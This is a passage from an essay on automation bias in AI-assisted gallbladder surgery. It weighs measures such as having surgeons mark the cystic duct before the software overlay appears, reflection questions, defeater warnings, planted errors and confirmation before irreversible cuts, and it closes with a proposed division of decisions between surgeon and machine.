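Telling surgeons to be careful does little, so it makes more sense to change what they have to do.

The simplest change is to make the surgeon mark the cystic duct on the plain image before the software overlays its suggestion. The software's mark then can't influence hers, and she has to find the duct herself. Aubreville's pathology experiment suggests that this won't be enough by itself, because experts sometimes gave up correct judgements they had made alone. Any disagreement between the surgeon and the software must therefore also lead to another test. Marking the duct might take half a minute. The larger drawback is that the overlay can't help with the dissection done before it appears.

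Jovchevski and colleagues propose a Reflection Machine, software that uses questions to make people reconsider a system's recommendation. A version for medical decisions already exists. Before clinicians can act on a recommendation, it shows them questions about why the system might have made it, what else could explain the findings and whether this patient is unusual. In gallbladder surgery, one question might be what the surgeon would expect to see if the tube in front of her were the common bile duct.

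The questions could also mislead the surgeon. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that a question asserts nothing, so it gives her less to follow blindly. This is only partly convincing, since a question about the duct may draw her attention away from the artery. If she gets the same question in every operation, she will probably start giving the same answer without looking. Their argument is also philosophical rather than based on a trial, and they limit it to tasks without severe time pressure.

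Another proposal is a warning, called a defeater, that appears when a particular output may be unreliable and makes the user check another source. In surgery, smoke or blood on the lens could trigger one. Defeaters seem more promising than routine questions because they take up the surgeon's attention only when there is a reason. But they can't catch errors that the software makes with a clear view and high confidence.

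Explanations are a more popular remedy but have less support. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which explanations did not reliably stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes led them to accept more of them. In a 2025 experiment, people trusted a home healthcare robot too much whether it explained itself a little or a lot. An explanation can help a surgeon who is already looking for a mistake, but it can also make a wrong suggestion sound well founded.

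How carefully clinicians check a machine's work also seems to depend on what the hospital holds them responsible for. Jovchevski and colleagues describe experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer errors with automation when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for a different part of the task. A hospital that judges its surgeons by how many operations they finish in a day should therefore not expect them to check overlays carefully.

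Planting errors in the software's output would show whether surgeons check it. Airports already do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The method is useful because good software rarely makes mistakes, so people get little practice at catching them. If a program is wrong in one operation out of 200 and a surgeon does 100 a year, she sees an error about once every two years. An hour of recorded video with ten wrong overlays would show her as many errors as 20 years of operations.

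The still-frame and mammogram experiments show that planted errors can measure over-reliance, but not that they cure it. A surgeon might become suspicious of every overlay, so the test must also include correct overlays and count how often the surgeon wrongly rejects them. Hospitals should run the test on recordings, never on live patients, because a surgeon who missed a planted error could act on it.

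Regular unaided practice is meant to preserve the skill doctors need to check the machine. Its benefit is uncertain because the colonoscopy studies disagree about how much skill doctors lose, but the harm to patients is easier to estimate. If AI raises adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points and doctors work without it in one examination out of ten, they will miss adenomas in about eight more patients per 1,000. That harm may be justified where the AI often fails. Practising on recordings and simulators avoids it, but takes up staff time and is less like the real task.

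Finally, the machine can wait for confirmation before any irreversible step, as STAR did in live pigs. This takes only a few seconds, but a surgeon can confirm out of habit. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that hospitals make agreement even easier when they require clinicians to justify rejecting the machine's advice but not accepting it. Asking for a short reason either way would remove that imbalance. When the decision concerns a duct, a reason such as "two structures enter the gallbladder, both seen from front and back" would be much better than "agree with AI".

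### One gallbladder operation

Here is how these measures could work in a gallbladder operation where an overlay identifies anatomy and a robot can place clips and cut. No hospital seems to use this combination yet, and the division of decisions is a suggestion based on the evidence above.

| Step | Who decides | What the machine may do | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to operate | Patient, with the surgeon's advice | Estimate risks | The surgeon discusses the option of not operating |
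| Method | Patient and surgeon | Nothing | She tells him her experience with each method and who could take over |
| How difficult it looks | Surgeon | Give its own estimate after hers | If either estimate is high, she arranges for help early |
| Clearing tissue around the ducts | Surgeon | Warn about dangerous areas | She does this step herself, which also keeps her in practice |
| Which duct is which | Surgeon | Show its labels after she has marked hers | If they disagree, nobody cuts until she has more evidence |
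| Clipping and cutting the cystic duct | Surgeon | Position the instrument, then wait | She confirms the critical view and gives a reason |
| Stopping or changing method | Surgeon, though anyone in the team can call for a pause | Pause before a cut and recommend open surgery | Only the surgeon can restart the robot |
| Review afterwards | Hospital | Record disagreements | Someone compares them with what happened to the patients |

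The row on identifying the ducts is the most important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the surgeon mislabels the duct in 1% of operations and the software in 5%, and that their errors are unrelated. They would disagree in about 59 of every 1,000 operations, and the surgeon would do another test in each. Both would be wrong in only one operation in 2,000.

Scarring makes the anatomy harder for both the surgeon and the software to identify, so they would make the same mistake more often than if their errors were unrelated. Their agreement therefore can't replace the critical view of safety. If both identify a structure as the cystic duct but the surgeon doesn't have that view, she shouldn't cut. Showing her the software's overlay before she makes her own judgment would make shared errors worse, since she would be more likely to repeat its mistakes.

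The main drawback is the extra tests. Imaging the ducts with dye takes time, and in most of those 59 operations it would only confirm that the surgeon was right. Hospitals would be tempted to drop the rule after a few months of apparently pointless delays. They could reduce the number of tests by improving the software, or by letting a second surgeon look at the video before anyone injects dye.

The robot's power to pause also needs a limit. Pausing before it cuts the cystic duct is usually safe, because the patient can wait. If an artery is already bleeding, the surgeon has to be able to override the pause at once or convert to open surgery. She has no time then for questions, second opinions or a written reason, and the outcome depends on whether she has kept up her skills.
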